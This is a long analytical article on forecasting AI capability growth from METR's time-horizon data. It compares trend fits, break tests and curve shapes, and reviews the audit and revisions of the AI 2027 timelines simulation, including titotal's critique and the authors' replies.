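One way to test a start date is to check how well its trend line predicts later AI models. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, the original doubling time of 207 days predicts 150 minutes for November 2025. On its newer task suite, METR measured 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. On the original suite, the same calculation predicts 140 minutes and METR measured 289, but the interval of 110 to 1,268 includes the prediction. The long trend has been too slow since early 2025 on both suites,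 though only the newer suite is precise enough to suggest that the difference is more than noise.

The extrapolation starts from Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon, which is itself uncertain. If the true horizon is at the low end of its interval, the September 2027 date moves 119 days later, and if it is at the high end, the date moves 155 days earlier. Starting from the fitted line instead would make the forecast less dependent on one model's estimate, but the starting point would be too low if progress has recently sped up.

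### Which AI models the line includes

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 AI models on the new suite, and counts 11 of those as state of the art. It left out some because companies had withdrawn them, some because they needed different software, and some because they were far behind the leaders at release and unlikely to affect the trend.

The January announcement gives horizons on the new suite for seven AI models that each beat the one before: two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. An ordinary straight-line fit to the logarithms of these seven horizons gives a doubling time of 131 days. Fitting only the five models released since 2024 gives 90 days. These nearly match METR's 130.8 and 88.6, so the seven points are a reasonable substitute for the larger data set. The next table shows how refitting the line without one of the models changes each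 doubling time.

| AI model left out | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 days | 90 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 104 days | not included |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 137 days | not included |
| GPT-4o | 137 days | 120 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 130 days | 90 days |
| o3 | 133 days | 91 days |
| GPT-5 | 135 days | 91 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 133 days | 81 days |

The first GPT-4 has by far the most influence on the trend since 2023, because points at either end of a line have the most leverage over its slope and this one sits well above the line. Leaving it out brings the 167-hour date forward by about four and a half months. Claude Opus 4.5 is at the other end but lies so close to the line that removing it makes little difference, which is reassuring because its horizon is among the least certain.

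The trend since 2024 depends heavily on GPT-4o. Without that model, the doubling time rises from 90 to 120 days, and most of the difference from the 2023 trend disappears. METR's full data include other AI models from 2024, such as o1-preview, so GPT-4o should matter less there. An analyst who reports an acceleration since 2024 should still show the result without GPT-4o.

Leaving out one AI model at a time can miss the influence of a group. Removing only the November 2023 version of GPT-4 lengthens the doubling time slightly, but removing both GPT-4 versions shortens it to 90 days. Estimates for AI models from the same period may also share an error, such as a mistimed set of short tasks. A good sensitivity table therefore also shows the results of leaving out whole years or companies.

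METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it changed the task suite. The drop came from changes in the models' scores, not from the somewhat different lists of AI models that METR cautioned it had used for the two trends. Fitting a line to the same seven models' scores on the original suite also gives 165 days.

Counting only record-setting AI models introduces a small bias, because a model is more likely to set a record if its measured score is too high. Suppose each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. The higher score of two equally able models is then 0.17 doublings too high on average, and the highest of four is 0.31 too high. If the number of equally able models competing for the record grew from two to four over a two-year trend, this bias would add 0.14 doublings to the measured gain. At 131 days per doubling,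 the real gain over two years is 5.6 doublings, so the slope would be about 2.5% too steep.

### Claims of a break

Instead of choosing a start date, an analyst can keep all the data and let the line bend:

score = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the release date and τ is the date of the break. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. Epoch AI reports such a break in its capabilities index, where the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so c is about 0.9b.

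The strength of this evidence depends on how the analyst chose the break date τ. If the true trend is straight and the analyst fixes the date beforehand, perhaps because AI companies adopted a new training method then, a test at the usual 5% level will find a false break one time in 20. An analyst who tries many dates and keeps the one that fits best has more chances to find a false break. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false break would be 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%, with five dates and 64% with 20. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

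Searching for the date of the break also exaggerates its size, because the best-fitting date is often one where chance errors pulled scores down just before the break or up soon after it. If the analyst then treats the chosen date as known, the interval around the new slope will be too narrow.

Simulation can correct for the search for τ. The analyst generates thousands of artificial series that follow a straight line, with the real release dates and about the same scatter as the real scores, then searches each one for its best break using the same procedure that produced the original claim. If 15% of these series yield a break as large as the real one, the evidence for a break is weak, even if the ordinary test finds it significant. The analyst also needs to repeat the search in each bootstrap sample when computing the interval around the new slope.

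Some speed-up around 2024 is probably real. The growth rate in METR's data since 2024 is 2.2 times the rate over the whole series, and Moss found a visible kink in the data around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* provides a partly separate check because it combines many benchmarks and does not depend on how long tasks take humans. But the analyses score many of the same AI models, so they do not independently confirm the speed-up, and none of them dates the change to within a few months.

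A break can also be a one-time jump, after which progress continues at its old pace or a new one. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which pattern fits METR's analysis of Anthropic's AI models depends on whether unreleased models are counted. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fitted a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. A jump brings every later forecast date forward by the same amount, while a steeper slope brings distant dates forward by more.

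### Four curves through the same data

A bent line assumes that progress is steady again after the break. If progress is still accelerating, a forecast from the new slope will give dates that are too late. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss used the Time Horizon 1.1 results up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) to test whether steady and accelerating progress can be told apart in METR's data.

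Moss used an item response model to estimate the AI models' abilities and the trend together. In it, the average difficulty of tasks rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete them. Each task also has a *discrimination*, which measures how sharply it separates strong AI models from weak ones. Each AI model's ability is the value of a trend curve at its release date plus a random deviation, because models released on the same day can differ in ability.

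Moss then tried four shapes for the trend curve. A straight line in ability gives exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic adds a constant acceleration, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. A power law can bend upwards or downwards, and in METR's data it bent upwards. A saturating S-curve levels off at a ceiling. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, which agrees with METR's 130.8 days.

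All four statistical models fitted the existing results about equally well. Their Brier scores were nearly identical, at 0.067. Their expected log predictive densities, which estimate how well each model would predict results left out of the fit, differed by at most about six points. Their forecasts differed much more. The table gives Moss's mean dates for horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets. Moss associates the 125-year horizon with AI Futures' forecast of an automated coder. The 80% columns separate typical horizons (for tasks of average difficulty) from marginal ones (for random tasks).

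| Target and curve | 50% horizon | 80%, typical | 80%, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Feb 2029 (Jul 2028 – Oct 2029) | Oct 2030 (Dec 2029 – Oct 2031) |
| One month, power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Apr 2028 (Aug 2027 – Jun 2029) | Jun 2029 (May 2028 – Feb 2031) |
| One month, quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Feb 2028 (May 2027 – Feb 2029) | Jan 2029 (Dec 2027 – Aug 2030) |
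| 125 years, straight line | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) | Dec 2032 (Oct 2031 – Mar 2034) | Aug 2034 (Apr 2033 – Feb 2036) |
| 125 years, power law | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) | Sep 2030 (Feb 2029 – Jun 2033) | Sep 2031 (Sep 2029 – Mar 2035) |
| 125 years, quadratic | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) | Feb 2030 (Aug 2028 – Jul 2032) | Dec 2030 (Feb 2029 – Dec 2033) |

The S-curve is missing because it levels off so early that it almost never reaches either target. The other three curves give dates ten months apart for a 50% horizon of one month, and 31 months apart for a 50% horizon of 125 years. The choice of curve therefore matters much more for distant targets, and forecasters have to base it on beliefs about AI progress that don't come from these data. Moss chose the quadratic because it is the simplest curve that accelerates, and calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. Moss also tried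 a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date, but the estimate of that date hardly moved from the starting assumption.

The one-month dates look late compared with the start-date table, where nearly the same doubling time gave September 2027. Moss seems to have meant a calendar month of about 730 hours, not a work month of 167. The fit gave Claude Opus 4.5 a typical 80% horizon of about 110 minutes in November 2025, and on the straight line the typical horizon reaches one month by February 2029. About nine doublings fit in those 39 months, which would bring 110 minutes to roughly 940 hours, much closer to 730 than to 167. Switching to a 167-hour month removes 2.1 doublings and moves the straight line's date for the 50% horizon forward to about December 2027, which eliminates most of the disagreement with the start-date table.

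Equal fit on left-out results is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If Moss left out individual results, as this measure normally does, an AI model's other results would still almost completely determine its estimated ability. The trend curve would then have little effect on the predictions, and even a badly wrong shape could score well. A harder test would leave out the newest AI models, fit the four curves to the older ones, and compare the resulting forecasts with what METR later measured. With so few AI models, this might not distinguish between the curves either, but it would test them the way forecasters use them.

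Adding older data did not help distinguish the four curves. Kwa had expected the straight line and a power law bending slightly upwards to fit best over the full range since GPT-2. When Moss refit the curves with those data, the differences in predictive score shrank to at most about three points. None of the four smooth curves fit the kink well. Moss had considered a bent line with a break around the release of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, but did not fit one because each run took so long.

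The starting assumptions, or *priors*, deserve more attention than Moss gave them. AI coding assistants chose them, and Moss did not test how other priors would change the results, reasoning that with so much data the choice would matter little. That is reasonable for the doubling time but less so for the amount of acceleration, which is hard to estimate from a short series of AI models and largely determines the 125-year dates.

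### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had published an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, while Moss's straight-line fit gave a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while Moss's typical and marginal horizons were 110 minutes and 5 minutes.

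The gap comes from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. In Moss's fit, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI model as an average task 4.7 times as long.

Kwa and Barry agreed that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, but both doubted that it was as short as Moss's estimate of 5 minutes. Kwa argued that noise in the human times flattens METR's curve and so shortens its 80% horizons. Removing the noise should therefore put the marginal horizon above METR's figure but below the typical one. Moss's typical horizon of 110 minutes fits this order, but the 5-minute marginal horizon does not. Barry's item response analysis did fit it, with marginal horizons about twice METR's.

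Barry was wary of Moss pooling measured and estimated human times, because pooling treats an expert's bad guess about a task's length as a real difference in difficulty. Barry had defined his own horizons using only tasks with measured human times.

Moss's own spread also seems too small to explain the whole gap between Moss's typical and marginal horizons, which differ by a factor of more than 20. Suppose an AI model passed every task below some level of difficulty and failed every task above it. It would have an 80% chance of passing a random task at the length where 80% of tasks fall below that level. On a bell curve, that level is 0.84 standard deviations above the average difficulty, so the marginal horizon would be 4.7^0.84, or about 3.7, times shorter than the typical one. A more gradual change from passing to failing would make the gap even smaller.

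The rest of the gap may come from discrimination. Strong and weak AI models have similar odds of success on a task with very low discrimination, so shortening such a task hardly raises those odds. A few of these tasks could lower the marginal horizon a lot. Barry pointed out that if discrimination varies by task, the horizon calculation has to allow for it. To check this explanation, an analyst could rerun Moss's code with one discrimination for all tasks and see how much of the gap remains.

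Moss conceded that METR's 80% figure is not a typical horizon but did not accept that it is a marginal one. A marginal horizon requires averaging over the differences between tasks, and METR's method has no such step, so Moss regards the figure as neither. Kwa and Barry reply that the curve absorbs those differences anyway. Moss also accepted that the 5-minute figure holds only if the listed human times are correct, and that any estimate of 80% horizons from the public data depends mostly on prior assumptions. The tenfold claim therefore has little support. Barry's result points in the opposite direction, and nobody has yet compared the two analyses on the same tasks.

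Even if Moss were right, forecasts would change less than a tenfold error suggests. The marginal horizon is shorter than the typical one by about the same factor for every AI model, so using it lowers the trend without changing its growth rate. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at 4.3 months each. Moss's typical and marginal horizons differ by more than a factor of ten, which delays both targets by 20 months on the straight line but only 10 to 14 months on the two accelerating curves, where later doublings are faster. Moss gives the example of a forecaster who weights the two accelerating curves equally and expects automated coding at a horizon of 125 years. Switching from typical to marginal 80% horizons moves that forecaster's date from June 2030 to April 2031. Switching from the quadratic to the straight line would move the marginal date by 44 months.

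### METR's update of November 2026

More data from harder tasks could eventually show which of these curves fits best. Lee wrote in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, which would be a remarkable acceleration if the scores were precise. But the interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate was wide enough to be consistent with the straight line and with both accelerating curves.

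The November results from Kinniment and colleagues include a section on robustness checks and an appendix on how they estimated difficulty. According to the title of their post, capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, writes that these results show some capabilities still growing exponentially.

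The summary also states that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was about seven months, and the four-month figure comes from the later trend that starts in 2023. Any comparison with four months therefore depends on that start date. The change of tasks could also affect the comparison, as it did in January. To separate the effect of the tasks from that of the start date, an analyst needs AI models that METR scored on both suites. Fitting one line to their old scores and another to their new ones shows how much of any change in slope comes from the tasks.

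AI models did worse on work that depends on judgement, such as designing evaluations that METR's staff would find useful. One likely reason is that companies train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the MIT Technology Review report, was not surprised by the weak results. He welcomed the more creative tests but said that much more work is needed.

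A trend line for judgement would need a finer scale than useful or not useful. When every AI model scores zero, the results cannot show whether newer models are getting closer to success. METR faced the same problem with GPT-2 and solved it by writing tasks that take a person a few seconds. To measure judgement in the design of evaluations, METR could have its staff grade each proposal on several levels, without knowing which AI model or person wrote it. It could then measure how scores change from one generation of AI models to the next and compare that slope with the one for coding.

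## Testing a forecasting model built on the trend

Extending METR's trend line gives a date when AI would reach a given time horizon. To get a date for an event, such as the full automation of programming, a forecaster also has to guess which horizon the event requires, whether the trend will speed up, and how much AI will accelerate its own development. Forecasters usually combine these guesses in a simulation that draws a value for each from a range, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of dates. Anyone auditing the result has to check the guesses and the code as well as the data.

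The simulation behind *AI 2027* has had an unusually thorough audit of this kind. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published it in *Timelines Forecast* in April, alongside the scenario, with a third set of estimates from forecasters at the company FutureSearch. In June, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique almost as long as the original write-up.

### The April 2025 forecast

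The simulation forecasts the arrival of a *superhuman coder*. With 5% of its computing budget, a company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The simpler of the two methods, *time-horizon extension*, starts from the 15-minute 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It counts the doublings needed to reach the horizon that a superhuman coder would require and converts them into months. It then adds time for making the AI fast and cheap, and subtracts the lead that companies' internal AI models have over public ones. Finally, it shortens the wait because better AI speeds up AI research. These are the main inputs, with 80% intervals in brackets:

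| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Required 80% horizon | 10 years (1 month – 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours – 2 years) |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 – 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 – 9) |
| Chance that doublings keep the same length / get shorter / get longer | 45% / 45% / 10% | 50% / 40% / 10% |
| Time to make the AI fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 – 30) | 4 months (0.5 – 30) |
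| Lead of internal AI models | 1.2 months (0.25 – 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 – 6) |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times (2.5 – 40) | 5.5 times (2 – 20) |

All horizons are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours. Only the first row comes directly from METR. The doubling time is a compromise between about seven months, from METR's long-term trend, and about three and a half months, from its trend since 2024. The other values are mostly judgement.

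The second method, *benchmarks and gaps*, starts later, at a guessed date when AI models match the best human on five of METR's RE-Bench problems. It then estimates the time needed to reach a time horizon of about a month and adds time for further gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps after the time horizon add up to 24.5 months of progress at the 2024 rate, while FutureSearch's add up to 62, which helps explain why FutureSearch's forecast is later.

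| Forecast for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 – 2039) | 2027 (2025 – 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 – after 2050) | 2027 (2025 – 2044) | 2032 (2026 – after 2050) |
| Including factors outside the simulation | 2030 (2026 – after 2050) | 2028 (2026 – 2040) | 2033 (2027 – after 2050) |

In the *AI 2027* story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than most of these medians. The team described 2027 as the single most likely year, and had picked it before building the full simulation, based on one member's estimate and a cruder version of the second method. The simulation therefore served more as a check on the scenario than as its source.

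### A curve that reaches infinity

titotal's main target was the superexponential option, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, the first n doublings together take

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D · (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10D. However many doublings a target requires, they all finish within ten times the length of the first. With D = 5 months, the totals are:

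| Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| 40 | 200 months | 49 months |

Solving for the horizon after t months gives

H(t) = H0 · (1 − t/(10D))^(−6.58)

The horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = 10D. The starting horizon H0 does not appear in the bracket, so it does not affect that date. With the forecasters' median of 4.5 months for D, this happens after 45 months, around the end of 2028. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

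The required horizon matters little for the same reason. Lifland's is about 80 times Jurkovic's, which adds 6.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, those doublings would delay the forecast date by 28 months, but on the shrinking schedule they delay it by only about eight.

A Reddit user demonstrated the problem by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. This adds 36 doublings, which should delay the forecast by more than 13 years at a constant rate. With shrinking doubling times, the forecast date for Lifland's threshold moves by eight months. In the full simulation, the most likely arrival date stayed in 2026, while the median moved to 2035 because about half the runs do not use shrinking doubling times. An auditor who checked only the median would have seen it move and might have missed the fault.

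Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, accept the algebra but reject the test. They argue that how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. By that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling, and nobody would forecast a superhuman coder this decade. Thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agrees that the test breaks the simulation, but considers this irrelevant to a forecast that starts from 15 minutes and regards nonsense beyond a singularity as an acceptable failure.

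The reply makes the curve coherent, but the published code let users change the two inputs separately. The reply also shows that the forecast is most sensitive to the first doubling time. The end date is always ten times that long away, so the forecasters' own interval of 2.5 to 9 months puts it 25 to 90 months away. By comparison, if the true starting horizon was 7.5 minutes instead of 15, Lifland's threshold would arrive less than a month later under the published code and five months later under the reply's rule.

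The 10% reduction matters too. The table uses a first doubling of 4.5 months and leaves out any speed-up from AI research automation.

| Reduction per doubling | Jurkovic's threshold (10 doublings) | Lifland's threshold (16.3 doublings) | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 months | 73 months | never |
| 5% | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
| 8% | 32 months | 42 months | 56 months |
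| 10% | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |

The April version fixed the reduction at 10% in every superexponential run, which titotal called crazy for such an influential number. thezvi agreed that nearly all the inputs needed more uncertainty, but noted that this could make the forecast dates earlier as well as later. Lifland has since replaced the fixed value with a range, which moved the median by only one month, probably because the effects of values above and below 10% partly cancel.

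### The case for shrinking doublings

The April write-up gave several reasons to expect doublings to get shorter, but one of them supported the opposite conclusion. The argument was that companies used to hold finished AI models back for longer, based on a rumour that OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after the main phase of its training, compared with one month for xAI's Grok 3. Suppose a company releases two AI models 24 months apart, after holding back the first for seven months and the second for one. It finished them 30 months apart, so the true rate of progress is slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland and Kokotajlo withdrew the argument.

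METR's trend had been faster since 2024, but titotal pointed out that this could be a temporary bump or a new constant rate, neither of which implies that doubling times will keep shrinking. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that the data are weak evidence and rely mostly on two conceptual arguments instead.

One argument is that long tasks have more in common with one another than short tasks do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these skills improves on many long tasks at once. titotal doubted this, because today's AI models learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones. thezvi found the effect obvious in people, since someone who can sustain a project for a year has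 solved most of the problems of sustaining it for ten.

The other argument is that a sufficiently advanced AI would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. Titotal considered this absurd. With the median inputs, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, too little time for computing power, data or staff to change much. Even an AI working 30 times as fast as a person would need 33 years to finish a 1,000-year task.

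Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Lifland and Kokotajlo measure a task by how long it takes people, so an infinite horizon only means succeeding often enough at everything people can do, however long it takes them. They also give the AI more time and computing power on longer tasks. They imagine human programmers sped up a hundredfold, who could make a hundred attempts at a task in the time normally needed for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. The programmers would also have to recognise the successful attempt, and independence is doubtful when the same people repeat the same misjudgements.

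If the argument is right, the curve must bend upwards at some point before AI outperforms people at every task length, but not necessarily as early as 15 minutes, where the bend started in 45% of Lifland's April runs. Lifland expects the effect to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of various doublings without seeing what they implied for the curve, the difficulty fell by about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and by about 30% between weeks and years. By these estimates, the curve was too aggressive for short horizons and not aggressive enough for long ones. He kept it because he found no better curve that was as simple.

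Lifland's revision of the simulation moved in this direction. Superexponential growth now starts immediately in 25% of runs and may start later in the others, becoming more likely as the horizon grows. titotal objected that this gives doubling times about a 90% chance of eventually shrinking, with no new evidence that they will. Lifland replied that the argument for superexponential growth is stronger at long horizons. They still disagree, and Lifland and Kokotajlo now think the earlier 45% estimate was too low.

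### Differences between the code and the write-up

In the code, titotal found that a prominent part of the second method had no effect on its result. The write-up fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI models would reach the target score of 1.5 during 2026. The simulation never used that curve. It drew the date from intervals the forecasters had typed in, which ran from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

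titotal first wrote that the authors had left these intervals out of the write-up, then retracted this because a table listed them. The remaining complaint was that readers would assume the fitted curve fed into the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the text implied otherwise but added a sentence saying that the fit had only informed their estimates.

They also disagreed about the curve's ceiling. The forecasters had assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out at about 0.5, near the scores that AI models had already reached, which meant that scores would never reach 1.5. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that it makes sense to use outside knowledge to set the ceiling. They are right to reject titotal's estimate, because METR's reference solutions score 1.0. But the scores available in early 2025 were not enough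 to determine the ceiling, so any date taken from this curve depends on the analyst's judgement. The forecasters eventually agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and dropped it from their next simulation.

The label "exponential" caused more confusion. It described horizon growth before the simulation added the effect of AI on AI research, but with that effect included, even the "exponential" runs accelerate. The authors now state this in the write-up.

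The most public discrepancy was in a chart of the horizon's expected path, which the team posted on its website and on social media. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the simulation used 10%. The chart also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the simulation had not produced the curve. Months later the team found that the curve did not match its caption either, because the code had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier.

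Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised but argued that the mistake had weakened their case. The chart showed longer horizons in 2025 than a typical simulation run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, so new results that matched the chart would have exceeded the simulation's path. This is a fair point about the direction of the error, but the chart still misled readers who took its match with new AI models as a successful test of the simulation.

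### Running the simulation backwards

A simulation that describes how AI progress works should also give sensible values for the past. titotal ran the simulation backwards and found that it implied AI progress was about 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

titotal blamed a poorly justified equation. Lifland and Kokotajlo traced the problem to a bug. The simulation uses a multiplier for the speed of algorithmic progress, which starts at 1.1 and rises to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. If p is the fraction of the way there, the code calculated

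1.1 · (8.5/1.1)^p

Lifland had meant to apply the exponential growth only to the part of the multiplier above 1:

1 + 0.1 · (7.5/0.1)^p

At the halfway point, the published formula gives a multiplier of 3.06, while the intended one gives 1.87. Algorithms account for half of AI progress in the simulation and computing power for the other half, so overall progress at that point was 2.03 times its normal speed instead of the intended 1.43 times. For dates before the start, p is negative and the published formula soon falls below 1, which would mean that AI tools slowed research down. The intended formula always stays above 1.

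Fixing the bug alone makes Lifland's median for the first method nine months later. The team paid titotal $500 for the errors the critique had exposed. They then checked the corrected formula against six people's estimates of the research speedup from earlier AI models, and its results fell within their range. The six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars working with the team, so the check shows that the formula fits the team's beliefs about past speedups but doesn't test whether those beliefs are correct.

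The fix also made the simulation's superexponential runs match METR's earlier horizons better, which the authors attribute partly to luck because they had not tested this before publishing. Constant-rate runs now match the oldest AI models worse. Counting back six years from a 15-minute horizon, halving it every 4.5 months gives about a hundredth of a second, while halving it every seven months gives 0.7 seconds. The bug had hidden this mismatch by slowing past progress in the simulation.

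Lifland and Kokotajlo warn against demanding too close a fit to a few noisy points, and they give less weight to results from before GPT-3.5. That is reasonable for a forecaster who thinks the trend changed in 2024. But they concede that the test would have led them to the bug before publication, which is a reason to run it anyway.

### Six curves through one series

Even a good fit to past data would not have shown that the forecast was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 80% horizons and could hardly tell them apart on the existing data. One was the *AI 2027* curve with refitted values (a first doubling of 4.6 months, with each later doubling 8.4% shorter), which reaches an infinite horizon before 2030. The other gives a horizon of a few months in 2030.

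titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust, and read off when they would reach the two forecasters' thresholds:

| Story | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter, oldest AI models ignored | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential with Jurkovic's median inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant rate, using the 2024–2025 trend | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
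| Slow acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at a 10-hour horizon | never | never |

titotal endorses none of these. The point is that an analyst can get almost any date by choosing a curve, and that the simulation's many extra inputs made the choice harder to see. Moss later reached a similar conclusion with formal fits to newer data. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited their own blog. They still defend the extra inputs, because a forecaster who leaves out the automation of AI research has to allow for it by intuition anyway, where nobody can inspect the adjustment.

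titotal's first two stories have already failed if one takes them literally. They required an 80% horizon of about 250 hours by mid-2026, while METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was about 70 minutes. That rules out two particular curves but not the idea of shrinking doublings, which a slower start or a smaller reduction would keep alive.

### The dispute over the word "bad"

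titotal's title called the timeline models "bad", and the conclusion advised people not to base life decisions on them. As a physicist, titotal expects a model that guides decisions to have either strong theory behind it or a record of matching data, and found neither here.

thezvi praised the substance of the critique and objected to the title, arguing that it lowered the forecast's status among people who would read no further. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda defended the word. He argued that titotal had already discussed the technical problems with the authors in private, and that the post was meant to tell a wider audience that the models did not deserve their prestige. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that such forecasts need traditional peer review. thezvi replied that a detailed public critique, with shared code and answers from the authors, already was peer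 review.

Lifland and Kokotajlo defend the model by arguing that people cannot avoid acting on some forecast. Someone who goes to law school is betting that the degree will still be valuable in ten years. If they refuse to estimate when AI might change that, they are in effect assuming it won't be soon. Lifland and Kokotajlo think an explicit model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Another reader, who had set the chance of superexponential growth to roughly zero when trying out the code, admired titotal's technical critique but thought its philosophical conclusions were much too confident.

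The defence justifies publishing a rough simulation, since others could find its faults only because the team had released the code, but it is a weaker reason to rely on the dates. A model improves on intuition if it adds information the forecaster lacked, and most of the inputs here were the forecasters' own intuitions. Lifland accepted in the discussion that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer to the write-up saying that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

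### Revisions and the successor

Lifland had already revised the simulation before titotal's critique appeared, largely in response to suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The revision carries the date 7 May 2025 but went online in June without an announcement, for which Lifland apologised. Lifland and Jurkovic's page lists the effect of each change on Lifland's medians, in months:

| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
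|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | +13 | +8 |
| Chance of shrinking doublings rises with the horizon | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of computing power | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about the 10% reduction | +1 | +1 |

Each figure comes from 5,000 simulated runs and could be off by a month or two. The largest change concerns how the simulation turns extra research effort into progress, which got far less public attention than the superexponential curve. In total, the revision moved the median of the first method from August 2027 to February 2029. Fixing the interpolation bug then moved it to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

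Lifland and Kokotajlo call corrections of this size normal in a young field and stress that 30% is still a serious possibility. Both points are fair, but a reader in April 2025 could not have known that the median would move by 27 months once two critics had examined it.

The team released a new simulation on 31 December 2025. It combines the two methods by tracking the time horizon and then adding an optional gap, and it models research automation in more detail. Every run begins in 2012, so it can be compared with the past. The simulation keeps the superexponential curve, with a median reduction of 8% per doubling.

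The team has also changed its headline event to the *Automated Coder*, which arrives when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The April 2025 forecast was for a superhuman coder, so the dates are not directly comparable. According to AI Productivity (2026), the team's update for the first quarter of 2026 moved its headline median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was the switch to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, whose new tasks had steepened METR's trend. Some of the change in the forecast therefore probably reflects the new test rather than new progress in AI.

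In a later 2026 update, the team began combining three ways of estimating the date, including one based on how much AI speeds up research. Each forecaster chose how to weight them. The team also said that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival would not count against the forecast if companies or governments slow AI down.

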